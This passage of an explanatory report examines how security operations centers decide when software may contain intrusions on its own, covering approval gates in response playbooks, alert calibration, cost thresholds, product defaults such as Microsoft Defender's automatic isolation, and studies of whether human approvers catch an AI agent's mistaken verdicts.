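The formula compares acting now with waiting for a person, but software can also wait for more data. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats response as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender decides at each step whether to act or wait for another observation. The goal is to find the best moment to act, because waiting too long lets an intruder in and acting too early interrupts the service unnecessarily.

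The software counts severe alerts, warnings and login attempts every 30 seconds, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of an intrusion. For example, a probability of 10 percent rises to about 18 percent if the latest counts are twice as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation. The next counts may raise the probability further or lower it.

Hammar and Stadler prove that when one action is available, the best policy is to take it as soon as the probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed threshold. When several actions are available in a set order, each has its own threshold, which rises or stays the same as fewer actions remain. This second result requires that higher counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. In their experiment, the first action revoked users' certificates, the second blocked addresses that the detector had flagged, and the third blocked all incoming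 traffic. Like a careful analyst, the policy may require stronger evidence for the third action than for the first.

They trained the software in simulation and tested it on a working replica of a network with 31 components. The software stopped nearly all intrusions and rarely acted before one began. It clearly outperformed both a rule that acted on any alert and the widely used intrusion detector Snort, set to drop suspicious traffic. It did less well against two stealthier attackers, whose activity produced counts much like those of normal operation.

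These results come from an easier problem than a SOC faces. The attackers followed fixed scripts and did not react to the defense. The software learned when to act but not which action to choose. The researchers chose how much harm to assign to an intrusion and to an interruption of service, and different values would have produced different thresholds.

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) extended this line of work to a replica of an industrial plant with two water tanks. The software can reset a control computer, a tank's control process or everything at once. It receives only counts of network traffic and has to infer from them how far the attacker has got. One of the three attackers avoids machines that the software has recently reset. The best learned strategy performed nearly as well as one that had access to every move the attacker made.

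In simulation, the learned strategy also beat a simple rule that resets a machine when the expected cost of its current condition exceeds the cost of the reset. That rule, which closely resembles the formula above, probably did worse because it considers only the present step, while the learned strategy also allows for what the attacker may do next. The costs were again the researchers' own, and Le and Stadler have not yet included operational safety, which a real plant would need before it let software reset its controls.

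*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that even with perfect detectors, responding at the intermediate stages of an intrusion can be worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally. Which approach is better depends on how the attack develops and how well the responses work.

Other recent work tries to make such methods more practical. A learned policy goes out of date when the network changes, and *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) shows how to update it without repeating the whole computation. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) combines a language model with this kind of planning. In tests on logs from past incidents, its plans led to recovery times up to 22 percent shorter than plans from leading language models did, but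 the researchers had not yet tried it with security staff.

### What a quick check is worth

An approval gate is most useful when the person does something that could change the decision. *Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) studies this with a simulated chemical plant in which a group of sensors stops updating. The cause is either a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a frozen hardware module, which takes about an hour to replace. The two faults look identical, and the plant may shut down while the operator repairs the wrong one. A two-minute trace of the link would show which fault it is.

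Checking first was the best choice in 15.5 percent of the ambiguous decisions, and in 33.1 percent of those in a harder set of cases where the plant had no backup channel. In most cases, acting immediately or waiting was at least as good, even though the check took only minutes. The incidents were equipment faults, and an attacker who forged the evidence would make checking less reliable.

Ruzbahani also found that checking was best in only 1.1 to 1.3 percent of all decisions when they were scored with knowledge of the true cause, since someone who already knows the answer gains nothing from looking for it. Companies risk judging decisions with the same hindsight when they review an incident. Once everyone knows that the alarm was real, the ten minutes an analyst spent investigating look like a waste, even if investigating was right given what the analyst knew. A fair review would also count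 the false alarms that the same habit of checking had caught.

### Where p comes from

Many detectors give each alert a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) found that ranking alerts by confidence alone failed badly with one common type of detector. Its scores measure how unusual an event is, not how likely it is to be an attack, so a harmless night-time backup can get a high score.

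Even scores that detectors present as probabilities can be wrong. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports the average gap between several detectors' confidence scores and how often they were right. For two deep-learning models the gap reached 7.67 and 4.52 percentage points, although the same models had gaps of 0.68 and 1.98 points elsewhere in the evaluation. An error of 7 points is small compared with the server's 75 percent threshold but larger than the laptop's entire threshold.

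Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore recommend correcting the scores against known outcomes before applying any threshold. In their simulation, which involved no human analysts, combining this correction with a cost-based threshold reduced the cost of mistakes by orders of magnitude compared with a rule that escalated only above a raw score of 0.7. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they chose a deliberately strict rule as the baseline and assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

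A correction can also go out of date. Canale set a malware detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, then ran it on later months of data, where the rate reached 0.62 percent. The detector's ability to separate malware from harmless files barely changed, so someone who watched only that measure would have missed the problem. In the example with a million events, the same increase in the first detector's false alarms would cut p after the second signal from 50 percent to about 14 percent. The laptop rule would still make sense, but the company would isolate six times as many harmless laptops. Retraining Canale's detector every month kept its false-alarm rate below 0.2 percent in most of the months tested.

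The most direct way to estimate p is to count past cases. If a rule fired 40 times last year and three of the alarms were real, p is about 7.5 percent. But with so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, a range that includes values on both sides of the laptop's threshold. A wrong choice matters little when p is close to the threshold, because the two choices have nearly the same expected harm there. Ruzbahani likewise found that moderate errors in the probabilities did little harm, while treating the more likely cause as certain did more harm.

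### Guessing the loss, and deciding who pays

L(t) is even harder to estimate than p. An average loss of $6,000 on the laptop could mean that every attack costs about $6,000, or that one in a thousand costs $6 million and the rest cost nothing. A company with a few incidents a year can't tell these two cases apart from its own records. Figures from other companies help only if their networks and attackers are similar.

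One way to deal with uncertainty about L is to check whether a large error would change the decision. Take p as 50 percent. If L for the laptop is a tenth of the estimate, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and if it is ten times the estimate, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. The company should isolate the laptop in both cases, so it can automate that action with some confidence. For the server, the same errors put the threshold at 97 percent or 23 percent, so the decision depends on L. The company would do better to look for stronger evidence or a less disruptive action than to argue about whether the loss is $30,000 or $300,000.

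F can be just as uncertain. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) trained software to make containment decisions under several different penalties for mistakes. The version with the harshest penalty for false positives performed worst and least consistently, while more balanced penalties gave steadier results. F is also higher than the formula gives when many mistakes happen at once. If one faulty rule isolates every laptop, the company loses much more than $300 per laptop, because nobody can cover for anyone else.

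Lee and colleagues warn that trying to express every cost in dollars and every risk as a probability usually gives misleading results, and they recommend comparing relative sizes instead. Their advice works for the laptop, where F is plainly much smaller than L, but F and L are so close for the server that a company needs actual numbers.

The formula adds up losses for the whole company, but the people who set the rules rarely bear all of them. Lee and colleagues count the cost of a false alarm as a legitimate user losing access, and that user seldom works in the SOC. If the SOC's managers answer for breaches while the sales department bears the cost of outages, the managers have an incentive to set F too low and isolate too readily. A cautious analyst may instead act as if F were higher than it is, because everyone can see who took down the order server, while people tend to blame the attacker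 for damage done during a ten-minute wait.

The manager who runs the order system knows better than the SOC what an hour's outage costs, while the SOC can better estimate p. If the manager sets F in advance and agrees to the resulting threshold, the overnight analyst doesn't have to guess how much disruption the business would accept.

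## How do approval gates in response playbooks work?

After a company decides which actions need a person's approval, someone has to write that decision into a playbook. The playbook must specify who receives the request, how long that person has to answer, what happens if nobody does, and how the action ends. LimaCharlie publishes the code for its Mimikatz tutorial, so readers can follow one request from start to finish.

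### One request from start to finish

When a program called mimikatz.exe starts, the detection rule records the detection and sends a request to a separate approval service. The request contains the question for the analyst, a deadline of 600 seconds, the answer to assume if nobody replies, and a small package of data for each of the two possible answers. Both packages identify the laptop, but one includes the instruction "isolate" and the other "monitor".

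When an analyst presses a button, the service passes the matching package to a short Python program, which carries out the instruction. After an isolation, the program creates a record that names the approving analyst. If no one answers within ten minutes, the service sends the "monitor" package and gives the responder's name as "timeout".

The program carries out the instruction in the package without checking which button the analyst pressed. If whoever wrote the rule swapped the two packages by mistake, pressing "deny" would isolate the laptop. LimaCharlie shows how to test the workflow on an invented machine first, which would reveal the error. The program also needs a key to isolate machines, and that key works whether or not anyone has approved, so the gate depends on the workflow around the program.

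The sample code also records "denied" in its "reason" field both when an analyst refuses and when nobody answers. Only the field that records who decided shows the difference. A manager who counted refusals by reason might mistake alerts that analysts never read for ones they rejected.

The monitoring tag added after a refusal or a timeout is just a label, so it helps only if another rule or an analyst acts on it.

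### Who gets to answer

A request in a shared channel is more likely to get a quick reply, but whoever answers first decides. In Elastic's workflows, the first response resumes the playbook and the software rejects any later ones. An analyst who is still reading the logs when a colleague presses "approve" will finish too late to affect the decision.

A playbook can instead send the request to whoever started it, an option described in Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block*. If an automatic alert started the playbook, there is no such person, so the step fails without sending a request. A team could easily miss this if they start the playbook by hand during testing, because the option works in that case.

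Cisco publishes a workflow in which one person asks to isolate a machine and another decides. An analyst picks the machine from a menu. The workflow looks it up, stops if it is already isolated, and otherwise requests approval from "Tier 2", usually the more experienced analysts who take over difficult cases. If they approve, the software isolates the machine, and if they refuse, it does nothing. Because an analyst has already judged the alert, the approver has fewer false alarms to catch than in LimaCharlie's tutorial, where a crude rule triggers the request.

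It can also be hard to prove that the right person answered. Elastic can post approval links in Slack, the chat service, and anyone who has a link can use it without signing in to Elastic's console. Each link expires quickly and works only once, but Elastic still warns customers not to use them for workflows that are destructive, affect production or are hard to reverse. An administrator can switch the links off to make approvers sign in, but an on-call analyst with only a phone may then take longer to answer.

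Elastic also advises putting the decision in the first line of the message and the evidence below it, so the approver doesn't have to search for it. One yes-or-no field and an optional space for notes are often enough. Its sample message includes the AI model's classification of the alert and the reasons for it, more than LimaCharlie's two names. But an approver who reads only the model's summary relies on the same software that proposed the isolation.

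### What happens when nobody answers

Every approval gate needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds, and products differ widely. LimaCharlie's tutorial treats a request as refused if nobody responds within ten minutes. In Elastic, a simple approval step waits 24 hours by default and a step with a form waits 72 hours, after which the step fails. In some versions, the form has no deadline. Microsoft gives staff seven days to approve the removal of a suspicious file, then treats the request as rejected. Seven days is about 350 times the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, so a deadline that long does little except clear old requests off the list.

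An approval gate can also let the response proceed when no one answers. In Sophos' managed detection and response (MDR) service, Sophos analysts monitor customers' systems. According to Sophos' *MDR threat response*, customers in "Collaborate" mode must give written permission before Sophos responds to a threat, but they can tick a box that lets Sophos act anyway if it has phoned every contact on their list and reached no one. Phoning several people is a much better test of whether anyone is available than posting one message in a chat channel.

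The third option is to escalate the request to someone else, such as the managers in LimaCharlie's suggested extension. This helps only if those people are likely to be awake.

Refusing by default when no analyst responds can be hard to justify. Ten minutes of silence gives no new evidence about whether the alarm is real, but it suggests that nobody will look at it soon. Because the expected wait is now longer, the case for isolating the laptop is stronger than when the software sent the request. Refusal still makes sense if the alarm is very probably false or if a mistaken isolation would be extremely harmful. But a company that was willing to wait ten minutes for an analyst should often isolate an ordinary laptop when none responds.

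### Sorting actions into tiers

An analyst can't calculate a threshold for every alert, so companies sort actions into tiers in advance. NIST notes that staff may find it easier and faster to choose a containment action by hand if the organization already has criteria. NIST suggests considering factors such as the system's importance, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organization can recover.

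Approval gates in a playbook depend mainly on four criteria: confidence in the alert, the importance of the system, reversibility and blast radius. In the previous section's formula, confidence is p. Reversibility and blast radius determine F, the damage from a mistake, and importance raises both F and L, the damage from waiting.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of example rules for SOAR playbooks and AI agents, sets out such tiers in detail. Software may isolate a machine without approval if the EDR software raises a high-confidence alert and Google's threat-intelligence service counts more than ten "malicious" verdicts on the file. The machine must also not be on a list of essential servers, and its EDR software must be responding. If the machine is labeled "production" or "high value", an analyst has to approve the isolation.

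The rules for accounts are similar. Software may disable an ordinary account after several high-confidence alerts and unusual activity, but it needs a person's approval to disable an administrator's account. For accounts on a list of executives, that approval must come from management or the most senior analysts. Disabling these accounts causes the most disruption, but they are also the accounts an intruder would most want.

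These rules have a weakness in the case of the laptop running Mimikatz. A well-known copy of Mimikatz would probably have far more than ten malicious verdicts, whether an intruder or a hired tester was using it. The second check therefore confirms what the program is, which the company already knew, but adds little evidence about who is running it. If an intruder used Microsoft's ProcDump instead, the program would probably fail the check because it is legitimate.

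A playbook can also require approval only in uncertain cases. Splunk describes an older playbook that prompts a person for approval before blocking a suspicious web domain, and suggests extending it so that certain scores trigger the block automatically and only the "gray area" needs approval. Analysts then don't have to approve obvious cases.

The table gives illustrative rules showing how the company in the earlier examples might combine these ideas. The last column lists similar arrangements from published documentation, though the details differ somewhat.

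| Action and target | Evidence needed | Who decides | If nobody answers | How it ends | Similar published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside domain | Strong reputation evidence; domain not used by a partner | Software; an analyst in unclear cases | Leave unclear cases unblocked and ask again on new evidence | Block expires after an hour | Splunk: 60-minute block after approval |
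| Isolate an employee's laptop, strong alert | Two signals with different likely causes of error | Software, then an analyst reviews | Laptop stays isolated and the software pages the on-call analyst | Analyst releases it | Microsoft: automatic isolation of workstations |
| Isolate an employee's laptop, weak alert | One rule, such as a program's name | Analyst | Isolate after ten minutes | Analyst releases it | Elastic: approval after an AI model classifies the case |
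| Disable an administrator's account | Several alerts about the account | Senior analyst | Phone the next person on the list | Administrator re-enables it after a password change | *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*: human approval |
| Isolate the order server | Strong alert plus an analyst's investigation | Senior analyst, under limits agreed with the sales department | By day, phone the next person; at night, isolate | Tested restart procedure | Cisco: isolation with Tier 2 approval |

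A new playbook can start one tier stricter than the table suggests. Elastic recommends asking for approval on each action during the first few runs, then removing the gate once staff trust the playbook. Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* treats the approval prompt as either a temporary way to build confidence or a permanent step. A few good runs are weak evidence, though, because a playbook that makes a mistake in one run out of 20 has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten runs without one.

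### Systems that software must leave alone

A never-contain list names the systems, accounts and addresses that automation may not act on without human approval. It usually includes servers that other systems depend on, such as the domain controllers that handle logins for a Windows network. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an unsigned blog post that draws on Microsoft's documentation, suggests adding machines such as trading-floor workstations and operating-room tablets. It recommends that business managers approve the list, because the security operations center can't decide alone which departments should tolerate an occasional mistaken containment.

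The list also needs a rule for alerts from the machines on it. If the playbook simply skips these machines, the company's most valuable systems lose their automatic response and get nothing in its place. An alert about a listed machine should therefore page someone faster than an ordinary alert. The list needs regular checks as well, since a server that was essential three years ago may now be unused and unpatched.

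A less drastic action can make some exceptions unnecessary. According to trackr.live, Microsoft's software blocks particular kinds of traffic on domain controllers and the servers that assign and look up network addresses, rather than fully isolating them. This leaves their essential functions running.

### Too many requests and too many actions

A program that keeps restarting can set off the same rule dozens of times, so the setup in LimaCharlie's tutorial sends at most one approval request per machine per hour. This spares analysts repeated requests, but one missed request can leave a machine without another for an hour, even though the first is automatically refused after ten minutes. Suppose nobody answers the first request, and the intruder runs ProcDump on the same laptop 20 minutes later. The software records the new detection but sends no request, because the limit covers all three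 programs in the rule.

This limit applies to each machine separately, so it wouldn't help if a faulty rule fired on every machine in the company at once. With 3,000 laptops, the SOC could receive 3,000 approval requests in an hour. If the playbook isolated laptops without approval, it would isolate all of them, which would cost at least $900,000 at the earlier estimate of $300 per mistaken isolation.

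A rate cap limits how many automated actions may run in a given period before a person must step in. With a cap of ten isolations an hour, the faulty rule would cost about $3,000 before the software stopped and paged someone. The same cap would stop the software after ten machines in a real ransomware outbreak, when the company most needs automated isolation. The person paged should therefore be able to approve isolating the remaining machines as a group instead of one at a time. A company could also set a lower cap for isolations that rest on a single rule than for those backed by independent evidence, since a faulty rule is less likely to cause the second kind.

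### Expiry and rollback

NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure should last when choosing one. Its examples are a workaround for a few hours, a workaround for two weeks and a permanent fix. Splunk's domain block ends after an hour. In Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, isolation that runs without approval lasts one day by default, and the company advises customers to leave the approval option off.

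Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistaken isolation that nobody notices, but it can also release a machine that an intruder still controls. Under the 24-hour default in Check Point's software, a laptop isolated at six on Friday evening would come back online at six on Saturday evening. If the SOC reopened at nine on Monday morning, the intruder would have 39 hours on the laptop before staff returned. A company without weekend staff should set the isolation to outlast its longest unstaffed period, or require someone to check the machine before release. A shorter expiry makes more sense for address blocks, because the attacker may soon abandon the address and a harmless customer may take it over.

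*Automated Response Playbook Criteria* requires a rollback procedure for each action and a check that the action worked. After isolating a machine, the software looks up its status in the EDR console and tries to connect to it from a test computer. If either check doesn't confirm the isolation, an analyst takes over. Without such a check, the SOC might stop watching a laptop that is still online. The criteria also call for an immediate review after any automated action that causes unintended harm.

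Automatic rollback also creates a risk, because a playbook that can re-enable accounts needs powerful permissions. An intruder who took over the playbook's account could use those permissions to undo the SOC's work.

### Authority at night

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) finds that companies often hire outside firms to cover monitoring during off-hours. These firms' analysts can read alerts, but they can do little about them unless the customer has given them permission to act.

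Sophos lets customers choose among three response modes. In "Authorize" mode, its analysts contain a threat and tell the customer afterwards. In "Collaborate" mode, they wait for consent, apart from the exception for unanswered calls. In "Notify Only" mode, they can't contain anything, and Sophos advises against staying in it for long. Sophos gives the example of a customer who is on vacation without a laptop when a ransomware attack happens. The customer can still approve the response by phone, but only if someone answers the call.

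NIST also suggests that organizations consider letting their internet and cloud providers contain some incidents automatically, such as floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The provider can often detect and stop the flood before it reaches the customer.

Automatic responses can also follow a schedule. Darktrace, which sells software that detects and responds to attacks, lets customers limit these responses to certain times, devices or events. It reports that many customers start by confirming each action and switch to full autonomy within weeks. A company could use the schedule to apply the earlier thresholds for the order server, requiring approval only while analysts are at work.

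### Products that act without asking

The gates described so far exist because someone built them into a playbook. Microsoft Defender, by contrast, runs some responses unless the customer prevents them.

Defender has two separate systems, which are easy to confuse. The first investigates alerts and removes suspicious files. Customers choose one of five levels for it:

- Under full automation, the software removes malicious files by itself.
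- One "semi" level requires approval only for files in core system folders, such as the Windows folder.
- A stricter "semi" level requires approval for everything outside temporary folders.
- The strictest "semi" level requires approval for every file.
- With no automated response, the software neither investigates nor removes anything automatically.

The folder rules are a simple way to estimate blast radius. Deleting a harmless file from a temporary folder rarely matters, while deleting one from the Windows folder can stop the computer from working.

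Microsoft made full automation the default for customers who joined on or after August 16, 2020 and had not set up their own device groups. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee writing as israelcohen announced the same change for existing customers who had signed up for early features (israelcohen (2021), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*). To support its recommendation of full automation, Microsoft reports that customers using it had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels of automation. The figure doesn't count harmless files that the software removed, and it doesn't show that automation caused the whole difference, because the customers who chose it may have differed in other ways. Some of the gap is also expected because unanswered approval requests count as rejections.

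The second system is automatic attack disruption, which isolated the machine at QNET. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them. Microsoft chooses the evidence that triggers attack disruption, whereas a company that writes its own SOAR playbook chooses the trigger itself. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

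Besides isolating a machine, the software can disable an account or "contain" a device. Other computers running Defender block communication with a contained device, so containment works even if that device has no security software. But according to trackr.live, containment does little for a laptop in a coffee shop, where there may be no other computers running Defender. Isolation works there because the laptop's own software enforces it.

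Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to build a never-contain list from accounts, groups of devices and network addresses. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. To exclude a group of devices, the customer has to choose "no automated response", because the "semi" levels don't stop attack disruption. That setting also turns off automatic investigation for the group, so a company that only wanted a person to approve isolation of its servers would lose automated help in gathering evidence about them.

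To turn off attack disruption altogether, a customer has to open a support case and briefly explain the decision. The customer then still receives alerts, but the software takes no action. The support requirement makes it harder for one administrator to remove the protection on impulse, but it also means a company worried about a faulty detector can't quickly turn the feature off on its own.

Undoing a single action is simpler. An analyst opens the incident, clicks on the machine or account and chooses to release or enable it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

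Releasing an isolated laptop can fail if it sends all its traffic through a company VPN, an encrypted connection to the office network. According to trackr.live, isolation can then cut the laptop off from Microsoft's console as well as from the intruder. The site also says that only Windows notifies the user of the isolation. A Mac user sees a broken network connection and calls the help desk, where staff may waste time trying to fix it unless they can see the SOC's actions.

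### How many teams let software act alone

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries from October to November 2025. Seventy percent said that AI in their security operations center could act with human approval, while 14 percent said it could act independently, including some remediation (stopping an attack or repairing the damage). Another 13 percent let AI only recommend actions, and 2 percent gave it no role in decisions.

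Most respondents held leadership roles, and executives were more likely than others to report high autonomy (18 percent did). If executives know less about daily practice, the true share could be below 14 percent. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, the part of the survey on security operations, 74 percent said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its outputs better. Yet 89 percent said they already had good visibility into its reasoning, so a lack of explanations may not be their only reason for limiting it.

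Other surveys that asked different questions found higher numbers. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) covers a report from the security vendor Kai in which 32 percent of organizations allowed automated remediation without approval. That report is about fixing known vulnerabilities, including by patching, so the figure isn't comparable with Darktrace's. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* puts adoption of automated incident response at 39 percent, but a company could count as an adopter even if its software only opened a case and gathered logs.

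Crowley's survey of 444 security staff gives no figure for unattended containment. It found that 79 percent use AI or machine learning, but only 36 percent have made it part of a defined workflow. At companies that use AI outside a defined workflow, an analyst may be asking a chatbot about an alert before pressing "approve", and the playbook would record only the analyst's name.

None of these surveys measures how many containment actions run without a person, and people's answers may not match their settings. A respondent may tell Darktrace that AI acts only with approval even though Defender removes files automatically at their company. Automatic removal may have been the default when the company signed up, and the respondent may not think of antivirus software as AI. Counting the actions in product logs would be more accurate.

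### Factories, utilities and hospitals

Isolating a computer by mistake mostly wastes time and money in an office, but in a factory, power plant or hospital it can injure someone. If software isolates the computer operators use to monitor a boiler's pressure, an analyst can reconnect it with one click, but that doesn't undo anything that happened to the boiler in the meantime. Containing first and reviewing afterward is therefore much less useful in these settings.

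A gate can be useful here even when the alarm is certainly real, because a short delay can reduce the disruption that containment causes. The formula in the previous section leaves this out, since it uses the same disruption whether the company contains a real attack now or later. A nurse who has two minutes' warning can move a patient to another monitor before the first one goes offline, and an operator can switch a process to manual control. The best approver is someone who knows the state of the patient or the machinery, which a SOC analyst can't read from a security log. That person may know little about cyberattacks, so the decision also needs the analyst.

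Many SOCs also have too little information about such equipment to automate much. In Crowley's survey, 16 percent of respondents said their SOC covered all of their at-risk industrial and smart devices, and another 29 percent said it covered some. Without good monitoring, a company can't estimate how often its alarms are real.

Microsoft's automatic isolation works only on employees' workstations that run Defender, so it can't isolate an industrial controller. But those workstations can automatically block traffic from an unmanaged device's address. If that device is a controller and operators monitor it from the workstation, the block has much the same effect as isolating either one. A plant that uses Defender should therefore consider adding its controllers' addresses to the never-contain list, even though the controllers don't run the software.

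Delay is also dangerous in industrial plants. Crowley notes that attackers have moved from office networks into industrial ones and disrupted physical processes. A plant can reduce the conflict between containing an attack quickly and staying in operation by letting software cut the link between the two networks while the controllers keep communicating with each other. Pre-authorizing this is safe only if the plant can run without the office network, which its engineers can test by disconnecting the link during planned maintenance.

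## Do human approvers catch the system's mistakes?

An approval gate always adds delay. It prevents harm only when the approver refuses a bad proposal, and refusing a good one does harm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, and 18 agreed that detecting and first assessing an attack takes a person. But they were judging the need for their own jobs, so tests with known answers are better evidence.

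### What approvers do with planted mistakes

The closest test of an approver is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running malware. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some, marking harmless emails as malicious and malicious ones as harmless, and giving plausible reasons.

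A false "malicious" verdict resembles a request to contain something harmless. Analysts accepted these verdicts 54 percent of the time, while the control group, working without the agent, wrongly called the same kind of email malicious 48 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the verdicts. But with only one such email per analyst, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 15 points. Whatever the cause, more than half of these mistakes got through, which should worry a company that relies on approvers.

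The analysts also rejected 12 percent of the correct "malicious" verdicts. In the trial, four out of five "malicious" verdicts were correct, so for every 100, an approver with these error rates would reject about nine of the 20 mistaken ones and about ten of the 80 correct ones. About 80 decisions would be right with or without the approver. Adding the approver is therefore worthwhile only if a mistaken containment does more harm than a dismissed attack, which isn't true of either the laptop or the order server in the earlier examples.

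Approvers do better when most of the system's verdicts are wrong. If only 20 of the 100 verdicts were correct and the approver's error rates stayed the same, the approver would refuse 37 of the 80 wrong ones and only two or three of the correct ones.

The earlier formula assumed that reviewers approve 10 percent of false alarms and dismiss 10 percent of attacks. With Bono's figures, the threshold for isolating the server at once would fall from 59 percent to about 40 percent. An approver inside a company might do better than these analysts, who came from outside Microsoft and couldn't phone the person who had received the email. Their payment scheme also awarded four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, which encouraged them to call doubtful emails malicious. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced analysts do better, rejecting 70 to 80 percent of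 false positives under time pressure, but the only source it gives is "SOC operational data".

The agent had a much clearer effect when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgment. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) also fear it. Requiring human approval for containment doesn't protect against this mistake, because software that judges an attack harmless doesn't propose any containment to approve.

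### Right answers without good reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts on six real alarms from their own SOC in Europe. The analysts used their usual tools and had 30 minutes, about five per alarm, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

The 12 analysts got 60 of their 72 decisions right, or 83 percent. An analyst who called every case a false alarm would still have scored 67 percent, because the researchers classed four of the six cases that way. Three analysts got the wrong answer on a computer that had tried to contact an attacker's control server.

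Only 22 of the 72 decisions were both right and correctly explained. In one case, 11 analysts recognized some developers' traffic as harmless, but only one could say why. Some analysts said they had relied on what felt normal. Such a hunch may come from years of experience and be worth acting on, but a colleague can't check it, and it is likely to fail when an intruder's activity also looks normal.

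Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted who could explain their decisions. One of the three weakest performers finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but hadn't looked at details such as the addresses and domains in the alarms. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the company's database of machines.

### False alarms and fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alarms, most of them false. A well-known possible case is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, the US retailer. A new detection tool spotted the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the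 alarm. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, describe the reason for the inaction as unknown.

The two teams also disagree about how much false alarms matter. None of the 18 analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed considered them a major problem. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 respondents said their tools often raised false alarms. In separate interviews, one analyst put the share of false alarms at 99 percent.

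Part of the disagreement may be about words. Most of that 99 percent were "benign triggers", correct detections of legitimate activity. For example, one company set off an alarm for a database attack every time it sold a certain piece of furniture, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. An approver would need to know what the company sells to recognize such a case.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether a higher rate of false alarms makes people worse at judging alarms. Its 51 participants, recruited mainly from computing mailing lists, security courses and a university's IT security office, judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. Both groups caught about 85 percent of the real attacks, but the share of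 escalated alarms that were real was typically 80 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second.

Most of this drop comes from the base-rate problem again, rather than from worse judgment. The first group wrongly escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had done the same, its share would still have fallen to about 40 percent. Both groups got about three-quarters of their decisions right. The clearer effect was on speed, since the second group took about 40 percent longer. Each session lasted under an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens late in a shift.

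None of these experiments followed analysts who answer approval prompts all day. The nearest evidence comes from outside security teams. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about the agents' permission requests. Three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop them from appearing. An analyst whose job is to judge such requests should be more careful, but may also see far more of them.

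### Two hundred requests in a shift

Suppose one analyst receives 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks and no other work.

Analysts in a user study for *SherAgent* (2026) needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that speed, 200 requests would take 33 to 67 hours, so the company would need five to nine analysts on the shift. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cautions that there is no standard way to measure this work, and that most industry figures record how long an alert stayed open rather than how long someone worked on it. Its own figure of ten minutes for a low-severity alert is an estimate from experience.

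| Task | Time per case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a simulated login alarm, with written rules to follow | 16 to 21 seconds | *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* |
| Judge a reported email from a folder of evidence | 51 to 57 seconds | Bono |
| Judge and explain a real alarm, using the SOC's own tools | About 5 minutes (the researchers' limit) | Moosmann and colleagues |
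| Handle a low-severity alert, including paperwork | 10 minutes (estimated) | *From Hype to ROI* |
| Investigate a high-severity alert | 10 to 20 minutes | *SherAgent* |

In the two fastest tasks, someone else had already gathered the evidence. So 2.4 minutes may be enough to judge a well-prepared request, but it is far too short for an investigation. An analyst who receives 200 requests without supporting evidence can only guess or let most of them time out.

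The average also doesn't show bursts of requests. If 30 requests arrive together and each expires after ten minutes, as in LimaCharlie's tutorial, the analyst has 20 seconds for each one.

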